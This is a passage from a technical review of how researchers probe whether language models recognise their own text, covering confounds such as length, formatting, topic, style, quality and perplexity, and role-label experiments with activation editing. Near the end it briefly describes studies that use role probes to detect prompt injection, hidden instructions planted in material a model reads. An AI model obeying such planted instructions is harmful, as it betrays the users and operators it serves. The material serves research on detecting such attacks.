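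Leinonen and Denny conclude that length doesn't explain the reversal, since GPT-4o's answers were longer and the detector still rated them as more human. But the detector could have treated brevity as a sign of machine writing, much as Llama 3's base model treated length as a sign of another author. The answers with typos fit this explanation, because they were the longest and got the lowest estimates of machine authorship, but their typos and slang could easily account for that too. The student-style answers fit it less well, because they were slightly shorter than the plain ones and the detector still rated them as more human. Rerunning the detector on answers of equal length would help show whether length explains the reversal.

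Ackerman and Panickssery found another reversal on short texts. They showed Llama 3 8B Instruct one-sentence news summaries, one at a time, without the article or the instructions. The model assigned its own summary a higher probability of being self-written than the matching human summary in only 40.6% of pairs. With the article and instructions, the figure was 61.0%. On two sets of texts of about 400 tokens, the figure was above 60% even without context.

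A trained probe would probably not make the same mistake on these student answers, because the labels show which class is which. But its AUROC could be misleadingly high, since length alone would give it 0.94 or more on every row of the table.

### Format

Models often add headings, bullet points or an opening such as "Here is a summary", and a probe can separate the classes using just one such habit. Researchers can forbid these habits in the prompt or remove them afterwards. Ardoin and colleagues' prompt forbade prefaces, labels, quotation marks, bullet points and line breaks. Leinonen and Denny removed GPT-4o's explanations from its programming answers because the students had submitted only code. Ackerman and Panickssery built one test set from answers on the website Quora and left out human answers containing words such as "I", expecting these to prompt stereotyped replies from the model.

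Some format differences come from the researcher's own files and are invisible on screen. Windows and Unix, for example, end lines with different characters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that Windows line endings survived when the researchers saved their data to a spreadsheet format and reloaded it. The extra characters changed how the model split the text into tokens, and that alone reversed the sign of a headline result. In a self-versus-other dataset, own text often comes straight from the model and other text from a downloaded file, so line endings could easily correlate with the labels. Passing both classes through the same cleaning code prevents this mismatch.

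Lowercasing text and removing its punctuation leave the words and their order unchanged, so if a model often uses the word "amid", it will still appear often in the cleaned text. These changes also produce text unlike most of the model's training data, and they can alter token counts, because a name that is one token when capitalized may become several in lowercase. Length matching should therefore come after the cleaning and use the model's own tokenizer.

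A text-only baseline, which is a classifier that sees features such as length or word counts but no activations, shows how much any of these measures has achieved. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* applied such baselines to two datasets for other concepts, one contrasting prompts that do and don't look like tests of the model, the other concerning refusals. Word counts scored 0.993 on both datasets, while length alone scored 0.595 on the first and 0.799 on the second. A low score for length is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of other surface differences. When a text-only baseline scores near 1, a probe's AUROC near 1 is no evidence that the activations add anything.

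### Topic

If a model's own texts and the other texts answer different prompts, a probe can separate them by subject. Suppose 80% of the model's own texts are about sport, but only 30% of the other texts are. A probe that detects only sport has an AUROC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75. The imbalance can be harder to spot, for example when the human texts are older and mention different politicians.

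Researchers usually control for topic by giving every source the same prompts. Each topic is then equally common in both classes, so a probe that detects only topic has an AUROC of 0.5. The BBC summaries already meet this condition. Wang and colleagues gave models the first 30 tokens of a human document, or the question a person had answered, and compared the model's continuation or answer with the original. Matched texts also need a grouped split, which keeps all texts from the same prompt together in either the training set or the test set.

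The two tasks still differ when the prompt is matched. BBC journalists wrote their summaries for readers of a website, while the models followed a list of rules. Wang and colleagues show that such differences can matter. They kept the human texts the same and compared models that continued a human opening with and without an added instruction. Several leading detectors did much worse when there was an instruction. An AUROC is therefore specific to the instructions and topics used. The sources may also choose different content under the same prompt. For instance, a model might tend to include the number of casualties and a journalist the name of the town.

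A probe can also learn cues that work only for certain subjects, even when prompts match. It might learn that the model writes "firm" where journalists write "company", which helps with business news and little else. To check for this, Ardoin and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on one news domain and tested them on the others. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | World | UK | Technology | Business | Entertainment |
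|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 0.9992 |
| UK | 0.9990 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9992 | 0.9978 |
| Technology | 0.9984 | 0.9972 | 1.0000 | 0.9988 | 0.9949 |
| Business | 0.9988 | 0.9992 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 0.9972 |
| Entertainment | 0.9980 | 0.9987 | 0.9992 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 |

The lowest value, 0.9949, is for a probe trained on technology and tested on entertainment, so the probes can't rely much on words specific to one subject. However, every domain consists of BBC summaries of one or two sentences, and the model followed the same rules in all of them. A cue such as length or the BBC's house style would transfer just as well between domains, so the test doesn't rule out such cues.

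A probe that works on unseen news topics may still fail on another kind of writing. Ackerman and Panickssery computed their self-recognition direction separately on each dataset and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions from the three datasets of summaries and short factual answers had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, but only 0.49 to 0.51 with the direction from the continuations. Laubrock's probes faced a similar change in the kind of text when they were trained on newspaper segments and tested on chat messages, which they ranked the wrong way round.

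## Style, quality and predictability

Length, format and topic can differ between two sets of texts for reasons that have little to do with who wrote them. Style is harder to classify as a confound, because a probe that detects words a model uses unusually often is detecting a difference that the model itself produced, and there may be no other sign of authorship to detect. Quality and predictability are hard to classify for the same reason.

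### Activations add no information about the author

When a model rereads a text without the prompt, its weights are fixed and the text is its only input. The text T therefore determines every activation and, through them, a linear probe's score, s = w · r(T) + b. If a person and the model happened to write the same sentence, the probe would give both copies the same score.

Every probe is thus a text classifier that uses the model to compute its features. Its AUROC can't exceed that of the best possible text classifier, which ranks texts by the likelihood ratio

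L(T) = P(T | own) / P(T | other).

This is the probability that the model produces the text, divided by the probability that the other sources do. Information theory has a general version of the limit, called the data processing inequality. If A is the author and I(A; X) measures how much some quantity X reveals about the author, then

I(A; r(T)) ≤ I(A; T).

Activations can still make information easier to use. Suppose a model writes "big" after words with an even number of letters and "large" after words with an odd number, while people do the opposite, and both use the two words equally often. A classifier that counts single words has an AUROC of 0.5 on these texts, but one that also uses whether the preceding word has an even or odd number of letters separates them perfectly. Both classifiers receive the same text, but only the second computes the feature that distinguishes the model's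 writing from people's.

A model may be unusually good at computing such features for its own text, because its weights determine how likely it is to write each token. Given the prompt and the sampling settings, it can calculate P(T | own) exactly by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, while an outside classifier has to estimate it from examples. The model has no similar advantage for P(T | other), which depends on how other sources write. If the prompt is included, the limit applies to the prompt and the text together.

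### Is style the signal or a confound?

Recognising one's own writing from the text alone must therefore rely on features of that text, and people disagree about which features should count. On one view, self-recognition consists of recognising one's own style. Someone who has forgotten writing an old unsigned essay may still recognise it as hers by its turns of phrase. Her recognition is real even though a stranger who had studied her letters could also identify the essay as hers. On this view, a researcher who removes every difference in style also removes what the probe was supposed to detect.

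On the other view, a signal counts as self-recognition only if it goes beyond generic style. Many models write long, tidy answers, so a model that uses length and tidiness to identify its own writing will also label other models' answers as its own. It will also label its own text as someone else's whenever the alternative is tidier. Ackerman and Panickssery's stricter definition, which requires a model to know its own writing style, is close to this view.

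"Beyond style" can sensibly mean either that the features must be specific enough to distinguish the model from similar models, or that the model must read its own text better than another model could. It can't mean beyond the text, since the activations add no information. A peculiar habit that only one model has would count under both definitions. The definitions differ on whether to count a cue such as length, which identifies the model in some comparisons and misleads in others.

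A text-only baseline can show how much of the separation a simple classifier could achieve from the text alone. In Laubrock's data, for instance, counts of words and short phrases separated human from AI text well. But a probe may match such a baseline while using different cues. To test this, a researcher can add the probe's score to the baseline as an extra feature. If that raises the AUROC on held-out texts, the score contains information that the baseline lacked.

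That extra signal may be unrelated to the model being the author. Activations encode grammar and meaning, which word counts capture poorly, so the probe may have better features for any text. A probe on another model's activations has much the same advantage, so it is a more demanding baseline. Neither baseline can decide between the two views, because the views disagree about which cues count as self-recognition, and a baseline measures only how well a cue separates the texts.

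### Claiming the longer program

*Style, Not Self* compares the authorship cues in code with the cues models use when asked who wrote it. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote Python solutions to public benchmark problems, 257 from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 150 from DS-1000. In the individual task, each model judged all of its own solutions and all of those by two other models, so about a third of the items were its own.

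The study scores these answers by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to claiming own solutions and rejecting others:

balanced accuracy = (P(yes | own) + P(no | other)) / 2.

The AUROC of the yes-or-no answers ranged from 49.4% to 58.2% across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. After correction for multiple tests, only Grok's results on HumanEval (54.0%) and DS-1000 (58.2%) differed significantly from chance.

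The models differed much more in how readily they claimed authorship. GPT-5 never did, and Claude Haiku said yes to at most 6% of items, while Grok and Gemini said yes to between 58% and 97%. In its best result, Grok claimed 89% of its own solutions and 72% of the others. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 38% to 67% and mostly reflected how often each model said yes. Claude Haiku scored 65.7% on MBPP, slightly below the 66.7% that a model would have scored by always saying no.

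The pairwise task used only the MBPP problems. The table lists the 14 comparisons by how often the choosing model's own solution was longer.

| Model choosing | Other author | Own solution longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek | 94% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku | DeepSeek | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku | 75% | 64.1% |
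| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku | 67% | 47.9% |
| Gemini | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini | 47% | 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku | Gemini | 25% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek | Claude Haiku | 11% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 5% | 29.3% |
| Grok | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |

The two percentages have a correlation of 0.93. Claude Haiku seems to recognise its own code when it is paired with DeepSeek's, but it attributes GPT-5's code to itself more than two thirds of the time. DeepSeek writes short code and did worse than chance against every model it was compared with. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, the model picked the longer solution in 59% to 87% of the pairs.

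Longer code often had more documentation. Every MBPP solution from GPT-5 had a docstring (a written description of what the function does), while only 17% of Grok's had one. When exactly one of the two solutions had a docstring, GPT-5 picked that solution 85.4% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer solution would have been right on 97.5% of GPT-5's pairs with Grok, while GPT-5 itself was right on 81.9%.

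To test these cues, the researchers removed docstrings, comments and type annotations (notes that state what kind of data a variable holds) and gave local variables neutral names such as "v0". The programs still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45.2%, even though its solutions were still usually longer, so GPT-5 had probably relied on the documentation. DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 30.5% to 56.5%. Ten of the twelve retested results were no longer distinguishable from chance, although their confidence intervals extended up to 14 points from it. The other two followed a remaining difference in length.

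A logistic regression on sequences of two to five characters could still often identify who wrote the cleaned code. On problems it hadn't trained on, it chose the right author in 93% to 96% of GPT-5's pairs and 58% to 83% of the others. The models had access to the same characters but did not use them. A probe would be trained on labelled examples, as this classifier was, so a high AUROC on code like this would not show that a model could recognise its own work when asked, or that its activations contributed anything.

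If recognition consists of style, accuracy should fall when style is removed, so the fall doesn't count against that view. The table is better evidence against self-recognition, because four of the five models tended to treat the longer and better documented solution as their own regardless of who wrote it. They were therefore using a cue that many authors share.

The study also tested whether models could identify code by a named author. GPT-5.3-Codex saw pairs of solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had to pick the one by Opus, and was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the solution with a docstring to Claude, but only 7 of Opus's 257 solutions had one. That would have been a sensible guess for Claude Haiku, which documented 98% of its solutions. GPT-5.3-Codex could separate the two styles but attributed them to the wrong models, so reversing its answers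 would make it right 92.2% of the time.

One result is harder to attribute to simple cues. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly picked the Gemini solution in 76.2% of pairs that matched it with a GPT-5 solution, while the best of seven rules based on length and documentation was right in only 52.9%. GPT-5.3-Codex may be familiar with the style of GPT-5, a closely related model. Its accuracy dropped to 57.8% on the cleaned code, which suggests that most of the cues it used were also surface features.

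An earlier version of the prompt leaked the answer by naming the two authors in the same order as their solutions. In eight of ten runs, the judges scored between 86% and 99%, apparently by matching the first name to the first solution. The same mistake would inflate a probe's AUROC if the probe took its activations from the end of such a prompt.

### Quality as a cue

Documentation is one sign of careful work, and models may label a text as their own simply because they rate it as good. St. Amand and colleagues tested this with up to 21 models and responses to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. They measured each model's general quality by its rating on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a larger rating gap means the higher-rated side wins more often.

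For each evaluator, they compared its accuracy against different authors with its rating advantage over them:

accuracy = β × (evaluator's rating − author's rating) + α.

All evaluators shared the slope β, but the intercept α varied by evaluator and type of text. Accuracy rose with the rating advantage in all four versions of the recognition task, and the advantage explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy within evaluators and types of text. In the pairwise version with both texts in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points per 100 rating points, and the average intercept was about 60%. The line therefore predicts an accuracy of about 75% against an author rated 100 points lower and about 45% against one rated 100 points higher.

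St. Amand and his co-authors also asked the models which response was better, using nearly the same prompt but without mentioning authorship. Models that identified their own text more often also chose it as better more often. In the pairwise format, R² was between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of text. R² was lower in the individual format, between 0.04 and 0.75, partly because both measures were close to chance and had little room to vary.

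This correlation could arise in either direction, since a model might prefer a text because it recognises the text as its own. The Arena rating results are better evidence that quality affects claims of authorship, because the ratings come from human votes and so can't be produced by an evaluator recognising its own text.

A model can also prefer its own text because it prefers that style. In *Style, Not Self*, Claude Haiku judged its own solution better than DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's in 63.4% and 64.2% of the same pairs. But Claude also picked the documented solution 76% of the time when it compared Gemini's code with DeepSeek's. On the original solutions, Claude chose its own code 11.8 percentage points more often than Gemini chose it. After the researchers removed the documentation and other surface features, Claude chose its own code 1.1 points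 less often than Gemini did.

Quality does not fully explain the accuracy. In the regression by St. Amand and colleagues, 21 of 23 evaluators have a fitted accuracy above 50% at equal quality ratings in the pairwise version described above, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval is above 50%. (A model tested both with and without written reasoning counts as two evaluators.) The highest fitted accuracies were 78% for Qwen 3.0 80B and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. In the individual version, which also uses balanced accuracy, the average was 54% and the highest was 61.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1. That average is within the range that *Style, Not Self* found for code.

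These figures come from a fitted line, and some of them extrapolate beyond the data. Llama 3.1 8B has a fitted accuracy of 64% against an equally rated author, but the study included no such author, because Llama's rating is the lowest and the next rated model is 82 points higher. Its actual accuracy was below chance on several types of text. When St. Amand and colleagues kept only pairs within 20 rating points, some models remained above chance, but too little data was left for a firm conclusion.

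Equal ratings also don't ensure that two texts look equally good to the evaluator. A model might prefer its own way of answering to that of an equally rated rival, and identify the text as its own for that reason. The study did not control for length or correctness either, so these could explain some of the remaining accuracy.

A probe could exploit quality more effectively than the models did, because it learns from the labels whether the model's own texts are better or worse than the others. A model that always picks the better text as its own would score below chance against a stronger author, whereas a probe trained on that comparison would still do well. Computing a separate AUROC for each author helps to reveal this. If the AUROC is high against authors whose ratings are far from the model's and falls towards 0.5 as the ratings converge, quality is a likely explanation.

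### Perplexity with and without the prompt

A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, so its own text might stand out because the model can predict it well. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.125) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

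Ardoin and colleagues used perplexity as a baseline for their probes on the BBC summaries. They had each model compute the perplexity of its own summaries and the human ones, and counted lower perplexity as a sign of own text. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | With the article in the prompt | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.997 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.994 | 0.475 |
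| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.971 | 0.523 |

With the original prompt, perplexity does nearly as well as the probes, probably in part because of the sampling settings. The models used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together have at least 90% of the probability. When a model rereads its own summary after the same prompt, the summary should therefore contain no token from outside that set, while a journalist's summary can contain many.

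Without the article, perplexity is close to useless for separating the Llama models' own summaries from others. If a summary reports a fire at a hotel in Cardiff, a model that hasn't seen the article can't predict "Cardiff", whoever wrote the sentence. Such names and events can affect perplexity more than small differences in wording do.

Ministral's AUROC of 0.323 means that the human summary had the lower perplexity in about 68% of random own–human pairs. Ardoin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Ministral's training data may have overlapped with the BBC collection, which would lower its perplexity on the human summaries.

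The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 on the same bare summaries, so average predictability can't account for most of their success. Ministral's perplexity reaches an AUROC of only 0.68 even with its direction reversed, compared with 0.9999 for the probe. But perplexity is an easy baseline to beat, because it is a single number with no training, while each probe combined thousands of activation entries using weights fitted to about 13,000 labelled summaries. Two texts with the same perplexity can also differ in where their surprising tokens occur, which a probe might detect. A trained classifier that counts words would have been a fairer comparison, but Ardoin and colleagues did not report one. They attribute the probes' performance mainly to "stylistic cues beyond length".

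### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Perplexity depends on which tokens actually appear. Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions before it sees the next token:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely. A model can have low entropy and still meet a surprising token, if it was confident about the wrong one.

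*From Simulation to Enaction* reports an experiment with five post-trained models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then processed all five models' answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This was also true when all five were told to write as a pirate, and when all five were told to write as a scientist.

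When all five models read every author's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own. The difference therefore depends on a match between the reader and the author. If Llama's answers were just easier to predict than the rest, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on them.

Gibbs' inequality doesn't guarantee the experiment's result. It states that if texts come from a distribution p, then −Σ p log q is never less than −Σ p log p for any other distribution q. On average, then, a source's text is at least as surprising to any other reader as it is to the source itself. The inequality compares different readers on the same text, while the experiment compares different texts given to the same reader. The experiment also measures entropy instead of surprise.

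The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those of about 70 billion. Llama 3.2 1B is smaller than any of these models, yet Ardoin and colleagues' probe for it had an AUROC of 0.986 on bare summaries. A probe can therefore probably separate a model's own text from human text without this effect.

The difference in entropy also depended on training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same entropy on the post-trained version's answers as on other models' answers, but it hadn't written any of those answers itself. The public checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B give a better test because each checkpoint read text it had generated. The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the difference appeared, but only when the text was in the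 assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers then extended the difference to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

Part of the explanation may be that unsurprising input makes a model more confident about what follows. To test this, the researchers took a fixed context with entropy H and appended tokens of different probabilities. If S is the surprise of the appended token, −log p, and H′ is the entropy after it, the results roughly followed

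(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

When the slope a is positive, a token less surprising than expected lowers the next entropy. The slope was similar for chat and web text, and for the base and post-trained models. In the chat format, β was also strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

Llama's activations contain information about both surprise and entropy. When the researchers averaged the activations for tokens with similar surprise, the averages lay along an ordered curve, and the same was true for entropy. A self-versus-other probe might therefore succeed by detecting how predictable a text is to the model. Pushing the activations towards high-surprise values raised the output entropy, but pushing them along the entropy curve changed it by at most 0.06 nats.

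The study reports average entropies, which don't determine an AUROC. Suppose a model's own answers and another model's differ by 0.2 nats in average entropy, and the entropies in each group are normally distributed. The AUROC is 0.76 if each group has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and 0.92 if it is 0.1 nats. Twenty answers per author would also leave considerable sampling error in either figure.

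### Memorised text

Predictability alone does not seem to explain which texts a model claims as its own. G. tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B Instruct famous passages it had memorised, including some from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model had very low entropy on these texts, but the probability that it claimed them was near zero, compared with at least 0.85 for its own summaries. The difference is large, though each condition had only about 30 texts.

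Low entropy is therefore not enough to make the model label a text as its own, although it may still contribute. A famous passage probably appears beside its author's name many times in the training data, which could override a general tendency to label predictable text as self-written. Routine material with no well-known author, such as a standard legal notice, would be a more demanding test.

Models' answers about authorship may also depend on different processes from their entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* notes that Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity predicted Llama 3 8B's answers poorly. Its own experiments tested whether a model can report that someone else wrote the start of its reply. The results suggest that such reports do not rely on the activation patterns that track surprise and entropy.

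G.'s result concerns answers, so it can't show what a probe would do. The equivalent test for a probe is to train it on ordinary texts by the model and by others, then score human passages that the model has memorised but the probe wasn't trained on. A probe that had learned to treat predictable text as the model's own would rank those passages above the model's output, so its AUROC on that comparison would be well below 0.5. The BBC summaries are a weaker version of this test, since the human ones were more predictable to Ministral and its probe still separated them almost perfectly. But that probe was trained on summaries from the same collection, so it could have learned that the human ones were more predictable.

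## Keeping the text fixed and changing its source

A model's own texts can differ from other texts in length, format, topic, style and predictability, and any of these differences can confound a probe. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by presenting the same text as a message from the assistant, the user or the system and measuring how the model's activations change. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which a chat template labels each message with its sender's role. Only this role label differs between the three versions.

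### Three copies of each text

The study covered 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. Its 150 texts were neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, such as an account of the entries on a ledger page, with no instructions and no "I" or "you". They came from 30 passages, each in five versions with different numbers. Li and colleagues used 15 passages (75 texts) for fitting and the other 15 for testing. In the main test, the message containing the text came first in the conversation, followed by a user message.

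A text-only baseline has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such data, because it gives the assistant and user copies identical scores.

A probe on activations can do much better, because the template's tokens differ and attention carries their effect to every later position, even if the template's tokens are left out of the average. Suppose changing user to assistant moves every activation by 0.1 along some direction, and the texts vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. The d′ is then 10 and the AUROC is practically 1. If the change moved the activations ten times as far, the AUROC would still be 1, and with 75 texts per class, Laubrock's cap would turn both results into a d′ of 3.50.

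The same probe could probably also separate user messages from system messages perfectly. An AUROC of 1 would therefore show that the label affects the activations, but not that the model treats its own role differently from any other. Li and colleagues report distances, changes in prediction, and answer rates instead of AUROCs.

### Does the assistant's copy stand apart?

Their main measure asks whether the user and system copies lie close together while the assistant copy lies further away. If D is the distance between the activations for two copies of a text, the ratio for the assistant is

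R_A = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)].

If the assistant copy is 5 units from both the user and system copies, and those two are 2 units from each other, R_A is 2/5 = 0.4. The user and system ratios are both 5/3.5, or about 1.43. A layer passes if the assistant has the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the held-out texts. Li and colleagues say that a model has a "self-index" if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth passes, either on the message or at the last token before the model's reply.

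Thirteen of the 25 models met this criterion. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant copy stood apart at all 64 layers in all 75 held-out texts. The count of thirteen is modest evidence on its own, because one of the three copies is always the odd one out. If each model consistently set apart one role chosen at random, that role would be the assistant in about eight models on average, and there would be about a 4% chance of it being the assistant in thirteen or more.

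The researchers also measured the size of the effect from the models' predictions. For each copy, they recorded the predicted next-token distribution at every position in the message. They compared these distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They then divided the divergence between the assistant copy and the nearer of the other two by the divergence between the user and system copies. The median ratio was 5.1 in the seven models that could also say which messages were their own, 1.3 in the six that had only the self-index, and 0.46 in the other twelve. In a typical model from the last group, the assistant copy was closer to one of the other copies than the user and system copies were to each other.

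Any early change to the input can alter later predictions, so Li and colleagues also measured the effect of a one-word change for comparison. They kept the text in a user message and changed one ordinary word in the sentence before it, for example from "hospital's record" to "school's record". Across 32 such pairs, the change in prediction was 8% as large as the assistant–user difference in the models that recognised their messages, and 81% as large in the models without a self-index (medians). The user–system difference exceeded the one-word difference by similar factors of 2.4, 1.2 and 2.9 in the three groups. Changing the role therefore generally has a fairly small effect, and the large effect in some models is specific to the assistant role.

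In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant–other difference also lasted through the message and was 99% as large in the last third as in the first. The user–system difference fell to 50% of its size in the first third, and the one-word difference fell to 39%.

### Saying who wrote the message

To test recognition, the researchers asked "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered "you", "the user" and "the system" as answers. A model passed if its rate of answering "you" was at least 0.10 higher for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models passed. The table gives their rates with written reasoning, except that MiMo's are from its default mode, which has no written reasoning. The last column gives the AUROC from the formula for yes-or-no answers, using either user or system messages as the comparison, whichever the model claimed as its own more often.

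| Model | "You" for assistant messages | Highest rate for another role | AUROC of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

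"Recognition" covers a wide range here, since EXAONE passed while disowning five in six of its messages.

All seven models are among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700, or 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. The pattern is also weaker in a more natural conversation, where a user asks for a description and the message under test is the reply. In that test, 13 of the 17 models had a self-index and five of the 17 recognised their messages. All five were among the 13, but by the same formula that would happen 21% of the time by chance.

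The 0.10 margin also affects which models pass. Moonlight-16B-A3B has no self-index and did not pass, because its average probability of answering "you" was 0.66 for assistant messages and 0.59 for the others. But a measure based on rank, such as accuracy on matched pairs, would show strong separation, because the assistant copy had the highest probability in 136 of the 150 texts. In Qwen3.5-27B, the assistant copy never had the highest probability in the 150 texts, so that model's answers also depended on the label, but in the wrong direction.

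### When the template adds more than a role name

Many templates mark an assistant message with more than the word "assistant". For instance, some put an empty reasoning block before it. These additions could make the assistant copy distinguishable for a trivial reason. All seven models that recognised their own messages have templates that add something before an assistant message, while at least seven of the twelve models without a self-index have templates that add nothing.

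Qwen3.8-27B's template has an option to leave out the empty block, so the block's role could be tested directly. With the block removed and reasoning off, the assistant copy was distinct at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the model, so the model no longer met the criterion. The probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning on, much of the effect remained, and the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own.

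When the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to the added tokens in the two gpt-oss models, the rate of "you" answers fell only from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger. The rest of the label is therefore enough for both models to answer "you" most of the time. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index without added formatting, though neither recognises its own messages.

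These results complicate Li and colleagues' suggestion that training a model to act as an agent may produce a self-index. They note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but have no self-index. The two older models also differ in their templates, which add no block. A fairer comparison would give all three models the same template, or compare checkpoints of one model before and after agent training.

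### Removing and creating recognition

The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the answers depend on this difference. At each layer, they used the fitting texts to find the eight directions that account for most of the difference between the assistant and user copies. If x is an activation from one copy, y is the activation at the same position in the other copy, and the columns of B are the eight directions, the edit is

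x ← x + (y − x)BBᵀ.

The result matches y along the eight directions and x along all the others. "Removal" gives an assistant message the user copy's values, and "installation" does the reverse. The percentages below show how much of the original gap in the rate of "you" each edit closed.

| Model and mode | Gap before editing | Closed by removal | Closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.76 | 100% | 65% |
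| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.32 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.19 | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 100% | 9% |

After removal, no model claimed more than 7% of its messages as its own. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15, and the models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content and simple multiplication. The random edits matter most for MiMo, where they closed 36% of a small gap. The evidence is stronger for the Qwen and gpt-oss models, where they closed at most 6% of a large gap.

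The edits show that the answers depend on a small part of the activations, but not where that part came from. The values in an installation come from a run that included the assistant's formatting, so they can carry the effect of that formatting into a user message.

The researchers used a guessing game to test whether the same directions affect behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. One message announced that its writer had picked a secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message was the assistant's and guess if it was the user's. Removing the directions made gpt-oss-120b stop acting as the number-setter in every game under the one system prompt the researchers could use. But Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning kept that role in every game after the removal, even though the same kind of edit had eliminated its claims of authorship. It may have worked out its role from something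 outside the eight directions.

### What an AUROC version would need

To get an AUROC from this design, a researcher could train a probe on assistant and user copies and test it on system copies. If the probe has learned to distinguish the model's role from other roles, it should score assistant copies above system copies and give system and user copies about the same scores. If it has only learned how the word "user" affects the activations, system copies could get any score. The researcher should also report average scores, because a tiny but consistent difference between user and system copies would also give an AUROC near 1.

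The templates should add the same formatting to every role, and all copies of a text have to stay on the same side of the split. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) follows the second rule in a study of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It trained role probes on 630 web documents and validated them on 70 others, with the same text in each role. Its reported AUROCs are for detecting attacks, so they don't measure how well the probes separate roles.

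A probe trained on identical text under different labels can still respond to style in ordinary conversations. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical web text under five labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), then applied them to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. On the model's written reasoning, the average probability of the "reasoning" label was 85% with the original labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. Style can't have helped the probe during training, so text that sounds like reasoning must move the activations in much the same direction as the label does.

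### The assigned source is not the author

Li and colleagues gave the models prepared descriptions, not text that each model had generated, so a model's "own message" is whatever the template attributes to the assistant. A model could recognise these messages perfectly and still be unable to tell its own text from another model's.

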